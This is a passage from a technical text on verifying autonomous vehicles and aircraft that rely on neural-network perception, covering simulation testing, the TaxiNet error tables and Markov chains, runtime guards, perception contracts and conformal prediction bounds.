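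One car would need about 340 years of continuous driving, and a fleet of 100 would need almost three and a half years. A single accident raises the requirement to about 4.7 million hours. A car that only just meets the target has a 95% chance of failing the test by having at least one accident, and even a car ten times safer would fail about one time in four. The same calculation gives three billion hours for the aviation figure mentioned earlier, one loss of control per billion flight hours.

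The result applies only if conditions stay the same and the software does not change during the test. Three million hours of daytime highway driving provide no such assurance about city streets or driving at night.

Simulation removes much of the cost. Ten thousand simulated cars running at ten times normal speed would cover three million hours of driving in 30 hours. Engineers can also concentrate on rare situations, such as a child running out from between parked cars, and repeat them exactly after changing the software.

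To turn simulated crashes into an accident rate, engineers have to know how often each situation occurs on real roads. If children run into the road ten times as often as assumed, the true number of accidents of that kind is ten times the estimate. The simulated pedestrians and drivers must also behave like real ones.

Testing learned perception in simulation also assumes that the network responds to artificial images as it does to real ones. A realistic appearance is not enough to justify this assumption, because an image that looks convincing to a person can still differ from a camera image in every pixel, and tiny changes can alter a network's label. Engineers have to compare the network's errors on simulated and real images of the same scenes.

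### What retraining does to earlier results

Suppose engineers retrain the two-neuron network on new data, and one weight changes so that *y* = 1.6*a* + *b*. The output stays the same for a car left of the centre line, but at the right edge it is now 1.6, which violates the limit of 1.5. The proof for the old network was correct, but it does not apply to the retrained network because it used the old weights.

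In conventional software, engineers can often show that a change to one module does not affect the others. Retraining can change every weight in a network, and a weight may affect the response to every image. Improving detection of cyclists at night could therefore worsen detection of pedestrians by day. After retraining, engineers have to run the proofs again, and the three million test hours count only for the old version unless they can show that the new one is at least as safe.

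Repeating the proofs takes seconds for some networks and much longer for others. A verifier attempted 60,000 proofs for the classifiers trained to be provably robust, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. It reached the limit on 2,994 of them, which took up about 35 days of computing time without producing an answer.

When the network changes, the requirement and the models of the surroundings remain usable. So do proofs about other components, if the new network still provides the guarantee they assume. Verification is much harder for a system that keeps learning in operation, because there may never be a fixed version to check. Leahy and colleagues suggest that such a system should assess how far the changes have weakened its original verification and warn its users. More ambitiously, it could run new tests or simulations and update the verification, but then engineers would have to verify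 the program that does this.

### Verifying the component or the system around it

There is a strong case that learned perception cannot be verified in any useful sense, because the property that matters has no formula, a useless network can satisfy the property that verifiers can prove instead, and direct statistical evidence takes millions of hours for each version. The case is weaker for small controllers with physical inputs, where verifiers prove or refute real requirements. Even a refutation is useful because it gives engineers a specific failure to correct.

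The usual reply is that people need assurance about the vehicle, not the network inside it. With the shields and controller monitors described earlier, the safety proof covers only the shield or monitor and the model it relies on, so a poor network merely makes the vehicle brake too often or take a bad route.

This reply works for decisions because engineers can define a safe command once they know the vehicle's true state and surroundings. But the filter usually relies on perception for that information, so it can approve a dangerous command when perception is wrong, as it did for the robot in A1 whose software reported B1. A radar can provide a second measurement, but it also makes errors, and some conditions may affect both sensors.

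A proof about the whole vehicle therefore still needs some statement about perception errors, but that statement can be much weaker than "the network detects every pedestrian". The car in the earlier example needed 21 metres to stop. Missing a pedestrian for a moment at 80 metres does no harm if the network reports the person well before the car is 21 metres away, but missing the same person at 22 metres can be fatal.

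## Can a perception network be replaced by a table of its errors?

A table can describe perception errors by giving the probability of each possible estimate for each true state. For the car that had to stop beside a pedestrian, the table had a single row, in which perception was right with probability 10/15. Engineers can fill in such a table for a real network by running the network on labelled images and counting its estimates for each true state.

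Several research groups have studied this idea with TaxiNet, an experimental network from the aircraft maker Boeing. TaxiNet takes pictures from a camera on an aircraft's wing and estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline of a taxiway and its heading angle. A conventional controller uses the two estimates to steer. Each picture has 360 by 200 pixels in colour, or 216,000 numbers, which is too many for the closed-loop verifiers described earlier to analyse the whole loop.

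### What simulation found

*Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) tested TaxiNet with VerifAI, a toolkit that generates test conditions, runs them in a simulator and records which runs violate a requirement. Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. The test runs started up to 8 metres to one side and up to 30 degrees off course, so the researchers gave the aircraft ten seconds to get within that distance and required it to stay there for the rest of the 30-second run. They varied the starting position, time of day, cloud and rain in the flight simulator X-Plane. In more than 4,000 random runs, the aircraft met the requirement 55.2% of the time and left the runway 9.1% of the time.

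The researchers then repeated the failed cases with the aircraft's true position in place of TaxiNet's estimates. The aircraft met the requirement every time, so the failures came from the network rather than the controller. TaxiNet did badly in the dim light of early morning and where another runway crossed the first and interrupted its markings. On clear afternoons its performance fluctuated because the aircraft's own shadow moved across the picture. The fluctuations disappeared when the researchers switched off shadows in the simulator.

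They also trained new versions of the network on images from the simulator, keeping the number of training images the same.

| Training images | Met the requirement | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original set | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| New set, conditions chosen at random | 82% | 3.9% |
| New set, conditions spread evenly | 83% | 0.6% |
| New set, with more images of the crossing and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

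The last version did better at the crossing but worse than the other two new versions on the rest of the runway. Further training the second network in the table with extra images of the crossing lowered its success rate from 82% to 73%. Fremont and colleagues consider even a 14% failure rate clearly too high for a safety-critical system, though TaxiNet is a prototype that Boeing does not intend to deploy.

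These percentages apply to the mixture of hours and weather that the researchers chose, which may differ from an airport's. A search that concentrates on finding failures provides even less basis for a percentage, and *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) notes that it gives no probabilistic guarantee. Each run also tests the camera, network, controller and aircraft together, so engineers who change the controller have to repeat all the runs. They could keep a table of the network's errors, because it does not involve the controller.

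### From counts to a Markov chain

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, replaced the camera and TaxiNet with a table of this kind. They had 11,108 labelled images from Boeing. They divided the distance from the centreline into five bands and the heading into three. A heading within about 11.7 degrees of the line counted as straight, and one beyond that, up to 35 degrees, counted as left or right. The aircraft fails if it turns more than 35 degrees from the line or strays more than 8 metres from it. The distance limit in the VerifAI study was much tighter, at 1.5 metres.

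The table for heading shows the number of images and, in brackets, the resulting probability.

| True heading | Images | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 7,035 | 4,748 (0.675) | 2,139 (0.304) | 148 (0.021) |
| Left | 2,101 | 91 (0.043) | 2,010 (0.957) | 0 (0) |
| Right | 1,972 | 744 (0.377) | 211 (0.107) | 1,017 (0.516) |

Each probability is a count divided by its row total, so 4,748 out of 7,035 gives 0.675. TaxiNet recognises a left heading far more reliably than a right one, possibly because of where the camera is mounted. Across all three rows, it puts the heading in the correct band for 70% of the images. A second table covers distance, which TaxiNet classifies correctly for 62% of the images.

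The researchers then combined the tables, the controller's rules and a simple model of the aircraft's motion into a Markov chain for the whole loop. The chain's size depends on the number of bands, not the size of the network, so the calculation is fast. PRISM, the probabilistic model checker used earlier for the household robot, took less than a tenth of a second on a laptop for a horizon of 30 steps.

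### Two wrong turns

The published model is small enough to work through by hand for the first two moves. Suppose the aircraft starts on the centreline, heading straight. The controller should keep it going straight, but a wrong estimate can make it turn right in two ways:

- TaxiNet gets the distance right (0.842) but reports that the aircraft is heading left (0.304). The probability is 0.842 × 0.304 = 0.256.
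- TaxiNet reports that the aircraft is left of the line (0.010) and heading either straight or left (0.979). The probability is 0.010.

Together, these give a probability of 0.266 for a wrong right turn. The aircraft is now between 1.6 and 4.8 metres to the right of the line and heading right. A second right turn would take it past 35 degrees. That turn happens only if TaxiNet reports that the aircraft is on the centreline and heading left (0.339 × 0.107 = 0.036) or makes a much rarer pair of errors (0.0005). The total probability of the second turn is 0.037.

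The probability of both wrong turns is therefore 0.266 × 0.037, or about 1%. Two wrong left turns are also possible, but their probability is only about five in a million because TaxiNet is so reliable when the aircraft is heading left. So an engineer with limited time should work on the images of aircraft heading right that TaxiNet reads as heading left, even though there are only 211 of them and ten times as many images of aircraft heading straight that it also reads as heading left.

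Leaving the taxiway takes at least three moves. The most likely sequence is a mistaken right turn followed by two failures to correct it. These have probabilities of 0.266, 0.199 and 0.172, which multiply to about 0.9%.

### Rejecting images by their activations

Păsăreanu and colleagues also added a runtime guard, a monitor that rejects some images before the controller uses the estimates. It checks activations, the values that individual neurons take while the network processes an image. They searched a separate set of 5,554 images for activation patterns that occurred only when TaxiNet was wrong by more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. One such pattern, a set of limits on the activations of seven neurons, matched 755 images, all with errors that large.

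The network calculates these values anyway, so the guard adds little computation. Engineers could also use other fast checks on single images, such as local robustness, but the researchers found that the available tools did not suit TaxiNet. When the guard rejects an image, the system takes another one. After ten rejections in a row, it aborts, which might mean stopping the aircraft or alerting an operator.

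Of the 11,108 images, 9,125 passed the guard. Among these, TaxiNet put the heading in the correct band for 76%, compared with 70% before. The counts show that the guard is a coarse filter. It removed 1,143 of the 3,333 images with a wrong heading band, about a third, along with 840 images for which the band was right. (Some of those 840 estimates may still have been more than 5 degrees out.)

The effect on the whole system is larger than the gain in accuracy suggests. Repeating the hand calculation with the tables for the accepted images gives:

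| Event | Without guard | With guard |
|---|---|---|
| Turns more than 35 degrees within two moves | 0.98% | 0.43% |
| Leaves the taxiway within three moves | 0.91% | 0.40% |

Both risks fall by more than half, partly because the guard happens to remove many of the most harmful errors. The probability of reading a right heading as left drops from 0.107 to 0.048. Păsăreanu and colleagues likewise found lower risks over longer horizons.

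The calculated probability of aborting is also very small. The guard rejects an image with probability 0.179, so ten rejections in a row have a probability of 0.179¹⁰, or about 3 in 100 million. Over 30 readings, that comes to about one in a million. But this assumes that each rejection is independent of the previous ones. If the guard rejects an image because the taxiway is dark, it will probably reject the next nine as well.

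### When errors last

The whole Markov chain relies on the same assumption. Păsăreanu and colleagues state that their images must be representative and that their distribution must not change over time. The chain also draws each estimate independently of the one before, so a wrong estimate does not make the next one more likely to be wrong. But the causes of error that Fremont and colleagues identified, such as dim light, shadows and a runway crossing, all last for many frames.

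Suppose that conditions such as the light stay fixed throughout a run and determine every estimate. In 26.6% of runs, the conditions would cause the first mistaken right turn, and in 3.7% they would cause the second mistaken turn if the aircraft got that far. The aircraft makes both mistaken turns in 3.7% of runs if the smaller group of runs lies entirely within the larger one, and in none if the groups do not overlap. The table is the same in both cases. For the three moves that take the aircraft off the taxiway, the table is compatible with any probability from zero to about 17%, while multiplying the probabilities gives 0.9%.

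Studies of cars also suggest that the timing of perception errors matters, which an error rate for single frames does not capture. In simulations of a car following another vehicle, *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) found that a car that rarely detected the other vehicle could still avoid a collision if each gap between detections was short. *The missing link* (2021), which sets out a safety argument for a car's perception, gives an example of a harmful sequence of errors. If rain makes a car misplace an oncoming vehicle in several consecutive frames, the car may misjudge that vehicle's speed and turn across its path.

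In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) dealt with one lasting cause of error, lighting, by dividing the TaxiNet images into bright and dark ones and making a table for each group. TaxiNet estimated the heading band correctly for 91.25% of the bright images but only 53.87% of the dark ones. When the aircraft was on the centreline and heading straight, TaxiNet got both position and heading right in 964 bright images and wrongly reported a left heading in 44. For the dark images, those counts were 499 and 621.

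The researchers then calculated the risk of either kind of failure over 40 steps. They assumed at least a 90% probability that the aircraft starts on the centreline and heading straight, and took the least favourable case.

| Lighting | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 3.0% |
| Bright for 20 steps, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark for 20 steps, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark throughout | 55.1% |
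| Drawn afresh at every step | 30.7% |

The last row corresponds to a single table for all images. Its risk of 30.7% is a reasonable estimate of the average. The accuracy figures imply that about 57% of the images are dark, and if each run were entirely bright or entirely dark in that proportion, the average risk would be about 33%. But 30.7% is ten times too high for a bright day and far too low for a dark one, so an airport that wanted to permit the system only in good light could not rely on that figure.

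Separate tables help only with causes that engineers have identified and have enough images of. Even in the table for dark conditions, estimates are independent from one step to the next, so the model still doesn't capture a shadow that causes TaxiNet to make errors for ten seconds. Engineers could add a hidden state such as "in shadow" to the chain, but they would need recordings of whole runs to measure how long shadows last, because separate images don't contain that information.

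The bands cause a further error. The model treats an aircraft 1.7 metres to the right of the line like one at 4.7 metres, although the pictures from the two positions differ and TaxiNet may be more reliable on one than on the other. In the model, a single turn always moves a centred aircraft into the next band, whatever its speed. Păsăreanu and colleagues also treated errors in distance and heading as independent. Watson and colleagues avoided this by tabulating the two together, but they still advise taking the calculated probabilities "with a grain of salt".

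### Ranges instead of single figures

Even if the images are perfectly representative, the counts are only a sample. For a straight heading, 7,035 images give the probability of a correct estimate to within about one percentage point at 95% confidence. For an aircraft far to the left of the line, TaxiNet chose the correct band in 101 of only 398 images, so the true probability could be between about 21% and 30%.

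A count of zero needs similar care. TaxiNet never reported a right heading when the aircraft was heading left, but with 2,101 images, the true probability of that error could still be as high as 0.14%. At that probability, the risk from two wrong left turns would be about twenty times higher, though still only one in ten thousand.

Păsăreanu and colleagues used a tool called FACT to turn the uncertainty in the counts into a range for the risk of the whole system. It was too slow to get beyond a horizon of four steps (in the published model, four readings and three moves) within a limit of two hours, and even this required them to leave out every transition with a count of zero. In a shorter test on the heading property, leaving these out reduced the running time from 141 seconds to 6 and hardly changed the range.

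Later work has removed much of this obstacle by using an interval Markov model, which gives probabilities as ranges. Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, applied one to a car that brakes for a parked vehicle. They divide the distance to the vehicle into bands and calculate a range for the probability of detection in each band. To address the problem of coarse bands, they then widen each range by an estimate of how much the probability changes across the band, which they get by fitting a smooth curve to all the data. PRISM can calculate the lowest and highest risk for such a model directly.

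The researchers compared the predictions with 500 braking runs in the driving simulator CARLA, 330 of which ended in a crash. Results from tables of single figures never included the true probability of safety, at any band width. Ranges without the widening step included it only for narrow bands. With the widening step, the predicted range included it at every width tested, but wide bands produced very wide ranges. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) build a similar interval model and also measure how well it fits data from a new environment.

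Watson and colleagues made long runs faster to calculate. They calculate the effect of 20 steps in bright light and in dark light once, which took about 80 seconds for both TaxiNet tables, and then combine the results for any sequence of lighting. A direct calculation with PRISM took 482 seconds for 64 bright periods in a row. Their method can also bound the risk when the order of bright and dark periods is not known in advance, but the bound is loose, at about 31% for one period and 67% for three. These calculations use point estimates, so they do not account for sampling error.

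Wider ranges do not solve the problem of lasting errors, because Cleaveland and colleagues' model still draws each detection independently given the state. Their 181,000 readings also came from only 500 drives. Successive frames from one drive are similar, so they contain less information than the same number of unrelated frames, and the standard formula can give ranges that are too narrow.

### Generating the images instead

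Engineers can avoid the independence assumption by keeping the perception network and replacing only the camera with an image generator. The generator for taxiing aircraft described earlier does this, but two of its inputs are numbers with no physical meaning, so it is unclear which conditions a proof covers. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) train a generator whose extra inputs are physical quantities such as lighting. A proof then covers every value within a stated range at every step, including light that stays poor for a whole run.

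Their new generator reproduced taxiway pictures more accurately than the earlier one, but they did not repeat the taxiing proof with it. They tested verification on a car that has to brake for an obstacle, dividing its starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. With an older generator of 32-by-32-pixel greyscale images, their procedure proved 6,536 cells safe and found failures in the other 3,464, taking 1,043 hours on a graphics processor. With the new generator, which produces colour images, it had reached a result for just over 80% of the cells after 550 hours.

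A proof of this kind gives a definite answer for each cell rather than a probability, so a rare combination of conditions counts as much as a common one. Akinwande and colleagues also trained and tested their generator on simulated images, and no formal result connects it to a real camera. A table made from real photographs has the advantage here, because its counts reflect whatever the camera recorded, even effects that nobody thought to model.

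## What must perception get right for the whole system to be safe?

With an error table, engineers start from a particular network and estimate the risk for the whole system. They can also work in the opposite direction, starting from the safety requirement and analysing the controller and the physics without the network to derive which perception errors the system can tolerate.

The car that had to stop beside a pedestrian is a simple case, because it needed ten acceptable readings in a row. To stop in the right place with a probability of 0.9, it would need each reading to be acceptable with a probability of about 0.99, because 0.99¹⁰ is about 0.90. Engineers can calculate this figure before they have a detector. *Pacti* (2023) describes a software tool that automates such derivations. The tool takes the guarantees for the whole vehicle and its controller and calculates what the object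 detector has to guarantee.

### The weakest assumption

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, derived a requirement that guarantees safety in the model, rather than safety with some probability. They used the taxiing aircraft again, this time with three bands for its distance from the centreline and three for its heading, so TaxiNet can report nine different estimates. The controller steers straight for three of them, left for three and right for three.

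The researchers first checked that the aircraft is safe if every estimate is correct, which would have revealed any fault in the controller itself. Their algorithm then has five steps:

1. It combines the controller and the aircraft's motion into one model, in which the estimate can take any value at any time. Every run that breaks the safety property ends in an error state.
2. It propagates errors backwards. Suppose the aircraft is right of the line and heading right, and the estimate is "on the centreline, heading straight". The controller steers straight and the aircraft leaves the taxiway. Perception cannot prevent this once it has issued the estimate, so the algorithm also marks the situation just after the estimate as an error. It goes back no further, because a different estimate would have avoided the problem.
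3. It makes the result deterministic. If the same observations fit several states of the model, the algorithm merges those states, and it counts the merged state as an error if any of its members is one.
4. It adds a state that permits everything, for sequences the model never produces, so that the result does not restrict them unnecessarily.
5. It removes the error state and every move into it. The remaining state model contains exactly the permitted sequences.

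The result is called the weakest assumption because it contains no unnecessary requirements. Păsăreanu and colleagues prove that a perception component keeps the modelled system safe if and only if it satisfies this assumption.

For the aircraft, the assumption leads to one requirement for each true state that the model can reach:

| True position and heading | Safe commands | Permitted estimates (of nine) |
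|---|---|---|
| On the centreline, straight | All three | 9 |
| On the centreline, heading left | Straight, right | 6 |
| On the centreline, heading right | Straight, left | 6 |
| Left of the line, straight | Straight, right | 6 |
| Right of the line, straight | Straight, left | 6 |
| Left of the line, heading left | Right | 3 |
| Right of the line, heading right | Left | 3 |

In the last row, the aircraft is more than 2.7 metres right of the centreline and heading further right. TaxiNet may estimate this state correctly, or it may output "right of the centreline, heading straight" or "on the centreline, heading right". Those two estimates are wrong but harmless, because the controller still turns left, as it should. By the paper's error rates, TaxiNet estimates both position and heading correctly in this state only about 31% of the time, but it gives one of the three permitted estimates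 about 74% of the time. The other 26% of estimates would take the aircraft off the taxiway or turn it too far.

Because the calculation leaves the network out, engineers have to repeat it only if they change the controller, the model of the aircraft's motion or the safety property.

### Monitoring without the true state

Engineers can use these requirements at design time, when a simulator or a set of labelled images supplies the true state. A test can then accept any estimate the requirements permit instead of only the exact one. Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest relaxing the training objective in the same way but have not tried it. Their industry partner uses the requirements to help specify what the network must do.

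In operation, a monitor cannot check these requirements without knowing the aircraft's true state. Suppose TaxiNet reports "right of the line, heading straight". The table permits this estimate if the aircraft is right of the line and heading right, but forbids it if the aircraft is left of the line and heading left. The aircraft relies on a perception network because it cannot observe its true state directly. Sometimes another sensor can supply that state, but often none can.

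The researchers therefore ran the algorithm again with only the estimates visible. The monitor it produced has 7 states, compared with 99 for the model of the controller and aircraft. With 101 distance bands instead of three, the monitor has 301 states and the model has 92,709. That calculation took about 82 seconds on a laptop. Each additional band adds only three states to the monitor, so running it on board would take very little computation.

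The monitor can be this small because the modelled aircraft starts in a known position and every command has exactly one outcome. The monitor can therefore infer the true state from the commands that the estimates have caused, without receiving it directly. Its seven states correspond to the seven rows of the table. For example, if the aircraft starts on the centreline and an estimate causes a right turn, the aircraft must now be right of the line and heading right, so the next estimate has to cause a left turn. A real aircraft, however, may drift in a crosswind or skid on a wet surface. The monitor's inferred state is then wrong, and it may accept a dangerous estimate.

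Engineers can add drift or an uncertain starting position to the model, but this makes the monitor stricter. Suppose the aircraft is heading straight and may be on either side of the line. If the monitor had the true state, it could accept six of the nine estimates, whichever side the aircraft was on. Without the true state, a left turn might take the aircraft off the left edge and a right turn might take it off the right edge, so the monitor can accept only the three estimates that make the controller steer straight. The aircraft then stays on the taxiway but never returns to the centreline.

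In some systems, no monitor based on estimates alone can guarantee safety. If the aircraft may be either right of the line and heading right or left of the line and heading left, it must turn left in the first case and right in the second. Every estimate is therefore dangerous in at least one case.

Păsăreanu and colleagues also calculated how often their monitor would intervene. The probability approaches 1 as the run gets longer, though more slowly for a more accurate network. Their published error rates imply that the monitor would abort about 8% of runs by the second estimate, 49% by the tenth and almost 90% by the thirtieth. These figures assume, like the error table, that each error is independent of the last. The coarse bands also raise the abort rate, because two wrong commands are enough to take the modelled aircraft off the taxiway. Even so, an abort rate of about half within ten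 estimates mainly indicates that the network is not good enough for this controller.

### Perception contracts

The weakest assumption does not take into account what any real network can achieve. A perception contract does. It assigns to each true state *x* a set *M*(*x*) of permitted estimates. If *h*(*x*, *e*) is the estimate that the perception software produces in state *x* under conditions *e*, such as a particular kind of light, the contract has to meet two conditions:

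- **Conformance:** *h*(*x*, *e*) lies in *M*(*x*) for every state and every condition in a stated range.
- **Correctness:** the system stays safe whichever estimate from *M*(*x*) the controller receives.

If both hold, the real system is safe throughout that range. Loosening the contract makes the first condition easier to meet but the second harder. A contract that permits every estimate trivially meets the first but is useless for the second. If the contract permits only perfect estimates, the second condition may hold, but no real network conforms to the contract.

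*Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues, 2021) studies an electric cart that uses a camera to stay in its lane. The cart travels at 2.8 metres per second and updates its steering every tenth of a second. It starts within 1.2 metres of the lane centre and must stay within 2 metres of it. One way to ensure this is to require that the cart's distance from the centre never increases between steering updates.

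The controller points the front wheels back towards the centre. With perfect perception, their angle to the lane is arctan(0.45*d*/2.8), where *d* is the distance from the centre in metres. At 1 metre, that is 9.1 degrees. If perception reports 0.7 metres instead, the angle falls to 6.4 degrees. If the heading estimate is also off by 6.4 degrees in the harmful direction, the wheels point straight along the lane and the cart stays 1 metre from the centre. Any larger error would make it drift outwards. At this distance, a contract can therefore permit errors of up to 0.3 metres in position and 6.4 degrees in heading.

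The tolerance shrinks as the cart approaches the centre. If perception gets the distance exactly right, the formula gives these limits:

| Distance from the centre | Largest harmful heading error allowed |
|---|---|
| 1.2 m | 10.9° |
| 1.0 m | 9.1° |
| 0.5 m | 4.6° |
| 0.1 m | 0.9° |
| 0 m | 0° |

In the published study, the researchers divided positions and headings into cells, for example 0.3 metres by 3 degrees. For each cell, they ran the perception software on at least 300 simulated images and fitted a line to its typical estimates to account for any consistent bias. They then used an optimisation program to find how far an estimate could lie from this line without breaking the requirement. The resulting contract meets the correctness condition by construction, and the researchers confirmed this with CBMC, a tool that checks C programs.

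They could test the other condition but not prove it. Hsieh (2023), in *Abstractions for Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems*, reports that over 90% of estimates fell within the contract in several cells of the finest grid, but very few did near the lane centre, where the permitted error is close to zero. He considers this a minor problem because a centred cart is in no danger. The proof still needs a valid requirement there because it proceeds from each step to the next.

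Hsieh also derived contracts that only forbid the cart to leave a safe region around the centre, and this weaker requirement largely removes the difficulty. The cart moves at most 0.28 metres in one step, so when it is centred and aligned, no single estimate can take it out of a region that extends more than a metre to each side. Coverage stayed low where the cart was near the region's edge and heading outwards. The result for the taxiing aircraft is similar. It tolerates any estimate when it is on the centreline, but only three of the nine possible estimates when it is off to one side and heading further out.

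### How much of a contract is proved

Aircraft landing is a harder test, because no useful contract may exist for all lighting conditions. In *Refining Perception Contracts*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) simulated an aircraft that uses a camera to approach a runway from 2.3 kilometres away and has to stay within a series of shrinking boxes. Their algorithm learns a contract from samples and calculates every position the aircraft could reach under it. If some positions lie outside the boxes, the algorithm divides up the starting positions, removes lighting conditions in which the estimates are poor, and tries again. It ends with either a contract sufficient for safety or a case in which the landing fails.

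For one set of starting positions, it found a sufficient contract after 12 rounds. The remaining lighting conditions amount to an operational design domain derived from the safety requirement, which engineers would have had trouble guessing. Dim light was acceptable if the sun's angle compensated for it, but in normal light the same angle produced glare that hid the runway markings. The aircraft stayed within the boxes in all 30 simulated landings under permitted lighting and left them in eight of ten under excluded lighting.

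The proof applies only if every estimate conforms to the contract. The researchers aimed for 90% conformance and measured 92.4% on about 40,000 samples. In the 30 successful landings, 98.6% of estimates conformed, but an average of about 14 per landing did not. One aircraft left the set of positions calculated in the proof, though it stayed within the boxes. The controller evidently recovers from occasional bad estimates, but the proof does not establish how many consecutive ones it can tolerate. The evidence that real estimates lead to safe landings therefore comes mainly from the simulations, and 30 successes out of 30 are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 10%.

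The measured share also depends on which states and conditions the engineers sample. Hsieh warns against treating this share as the probability that the system is safe. A network could conform on 99% of images and still fail in the one situation where the error matters.

### Reversing the contract

A monitor cannot look up *M*(*x*) in operation, because *x* is the unknown true state. It does have the estimate *y*, so it can ask which true states could have produced it:

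*M*⁻¹(*y*) = {*x* : *y* ∈ *M*(*x*)}

Suppose a contract guarantees that perception's estimate of the distance to the car ahead is never wrong by more than 5 metres. If the estimate is 30 metres, the true distance lies between 25 and 35, so a cautious controller acts as if it were 25.

In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) build a driving system on this principle. At each step, the system finds the set of possible states, selects the riskiest one within the region where a safe command exists, and passes it to the ordinary controller. They prove that the car stays safe if the controller is safe with perfect perception, the set of possible states contains the true one, and any command that is safe in a riskier state is also safe in a less risky one.

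Braking fits the last condition well, since braking hard enough for a gap of 25 metres is also enough for 35. Steering fits it less well. If the car may be anywhere from 0.5 metres left of the lane centre to 0.6 metres right of it, the riskiest position is on the right, so the controller steers left. If the car is actually on the left, steering left moves it further from the centre. One such error does no harm in the middle of a wide lane, but with greater uncertainty the car might leave the lane.

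The researchers tested the method in CARLA simulations of a car that keeps to its lane and follows another vehicle. Three roads, six kinds of weather and three steering controllers gave 54 scenarios. With perfect perception, all 54 were safe. With two standard perception networks, only the nine in clear weather were safe. In the other 45, all in fog and rain, the car left its lane or hit the vehicle ahead. The correction made 33 of those 45 safe, and the nine clear-weather scenarios stayed safe.

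| Steering controller | Unsafe without correction | Safe with correction |
|---|---|---|
| Pure Pursuit | 15 | 6 |
| Stanley | 15 | 12 |
| Simple kinematic steering | 15 | 15 |

In all 12 remaining failures, the true state was outside the set of possible states at some point. If the car ahead is really 20 metres away and the set runs from 25 to 35, even the riskiest state in the set places the car 5 metres too far away. Miao and colleagues trained another neural network to predict the set, rather than calculating it from a proved contract. The training data were 5,000 pairs of true states and estimates from three hours of driving. On new data, the predicted set contained the true state 91.2% of the time. All three controllers used the same predictions, so the differences in the table probably arise because each controller steers the car into different situations.

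With the correction, the car took 2.8% longer on average than with perfect perception, and never more than 5.2% longer. The researchers chose extreme weather, so the 73% recovery rate does not measure how often the method would prevent an accident in ordinary driving.

A system can also respond to uncertainty by taking another measurement instead of assuming the worst. In *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023) used this approach on a real quadcopter that had to find a landing pad by camera. A small network estimated a region in which the pad must lie. If this region did not fit in a 10 by 10 by 5 centimetre box, the quadcopter flew closer and measured again. It landed correctly in all ten trials, while the same program without the learned region failed in nine.

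The quadcopter experiment also shows that such a set depends closely on the conditions in which engineers collected its data. Most of the perception error came from a delay between the camera and the system that tracked the quadcopter's position. With the delay used in training, the region missed the pad in 0.19% of measurements. When Sun and colleagues lengthened the delay in four steps, the figure rose to 11.05%, although the camera, pad and perception software stayed the same.

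To handle deliberate attacks on perception, *GUARDIAN* (2026) proposes a filter that checks each command against a set of possible states. Its safety proof depends on two assumptions. Engineers can check one in advance, but they can check the other only during operation, because the effect of a disturbed image on the state estimate is too complicated to determine beforehand.

All these methods require perception to report a few physical quantities, such as a distance or an angle. Some robots instead act directly on a learned representation, a long list of numbers with no individual physical meaning. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) proposes writing temporal rules about such representations, for example that a gripper holding an object must not drop it before reaching the deposit box. A monitor can then check the rule without estimating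 the object's position, but engineers must still show that the representation reliably distinguishes a held object from a dropped one.

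## What becomes of a guarantee when the environment changes?

A bound on perception errors applies to the conditions in which engineers collected the data used to calculate it. When fog sets in or a robot moves to a new building, the engineers need to know whether the bound still holds and how much of the safety guarantee they can keep.

In the CARLA driving experiment, the researchers had to measure how often the learned sets contained the car's true state. Conformal prediction lets engineers choose this rate in advance. It depends on one precisely stated condition, so they can tell which changes in the environment invalidate the result.

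### A bound from 99 past errors

Suppose engineers drive a robot past 99 markers whose positions they know, and record the error in its position estimate at each one. They want a bound that has a 95% probability of covering the error at the next marker. Conformal prediction sets the bound to the 95th smallest of the 99 errors, which might be 0.4 metres.

The justification is simple counting. The new error can be smaller than all 99 old ones, larger than all of them, or in one of the 98 gaps between them, which makes 100 possible places. If all places are equally likely, the new error has a probability of 95/100 of being in one of the lowest 95, and is then no larger than the 95th smallest old error. For *N* past errors and a permitted failure probability *α*, the bound is the error with rank

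⌈(*N* + 1)(1 − *α*)⌉

counting from the smallest, where the brackets mean rounding up.

This guarantee holds for any perception network and any distribution of errors, provided the old errors and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Exchangeability is slightly weaker than independence. If all 99 markers were in daylight and the next one is in fog, the new error is more likely to be the largest than to have any other rank, and the 95% figure no longer applies.

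Even when the condition holds, 95% is an average. If one trip in twenty takes place in fog, a bound that fails on every foggy trip and holds on all the others still has 95% coverage. The coverage also depends on which 99 errors the engineers recorded. If the errors are independent, about nine in ten such samples give a bound with true coverage between 91% and 98%.

### Sharing a failure budget over a run

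A safety proof usually requires every estimate a robot makes on a trip to stay within its bounds. For a trip of 50 steps, engineers can divide the allowed 5% probability of failure equally, giving each step 0.1%. The total probability of failure is then at most 5%, however the errors at different steps are related.

This takes a lot of data. With *α* = 0.001, the formula gives a rank no higher than *N* only if *N* is at least 999, so each step needs at least 999 calibration examples. One recorded trip supplies one example for every step, so 999 complete trips are enough for all 50 bounds. Each bound is then the largest error at that step in 999 trips, which is far larger than the error on most trips.

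Engineers can instead record only the largest error in each trip. Nineteen trips are then enough for a finite bound, and errors within a trip can depend on one another in any way, as long as the trips are exchangeable. This removes the problem error tables had with shadows that last many frames. But the bound reflects the place where perception is worst, and the analysis has to use it everywhere.

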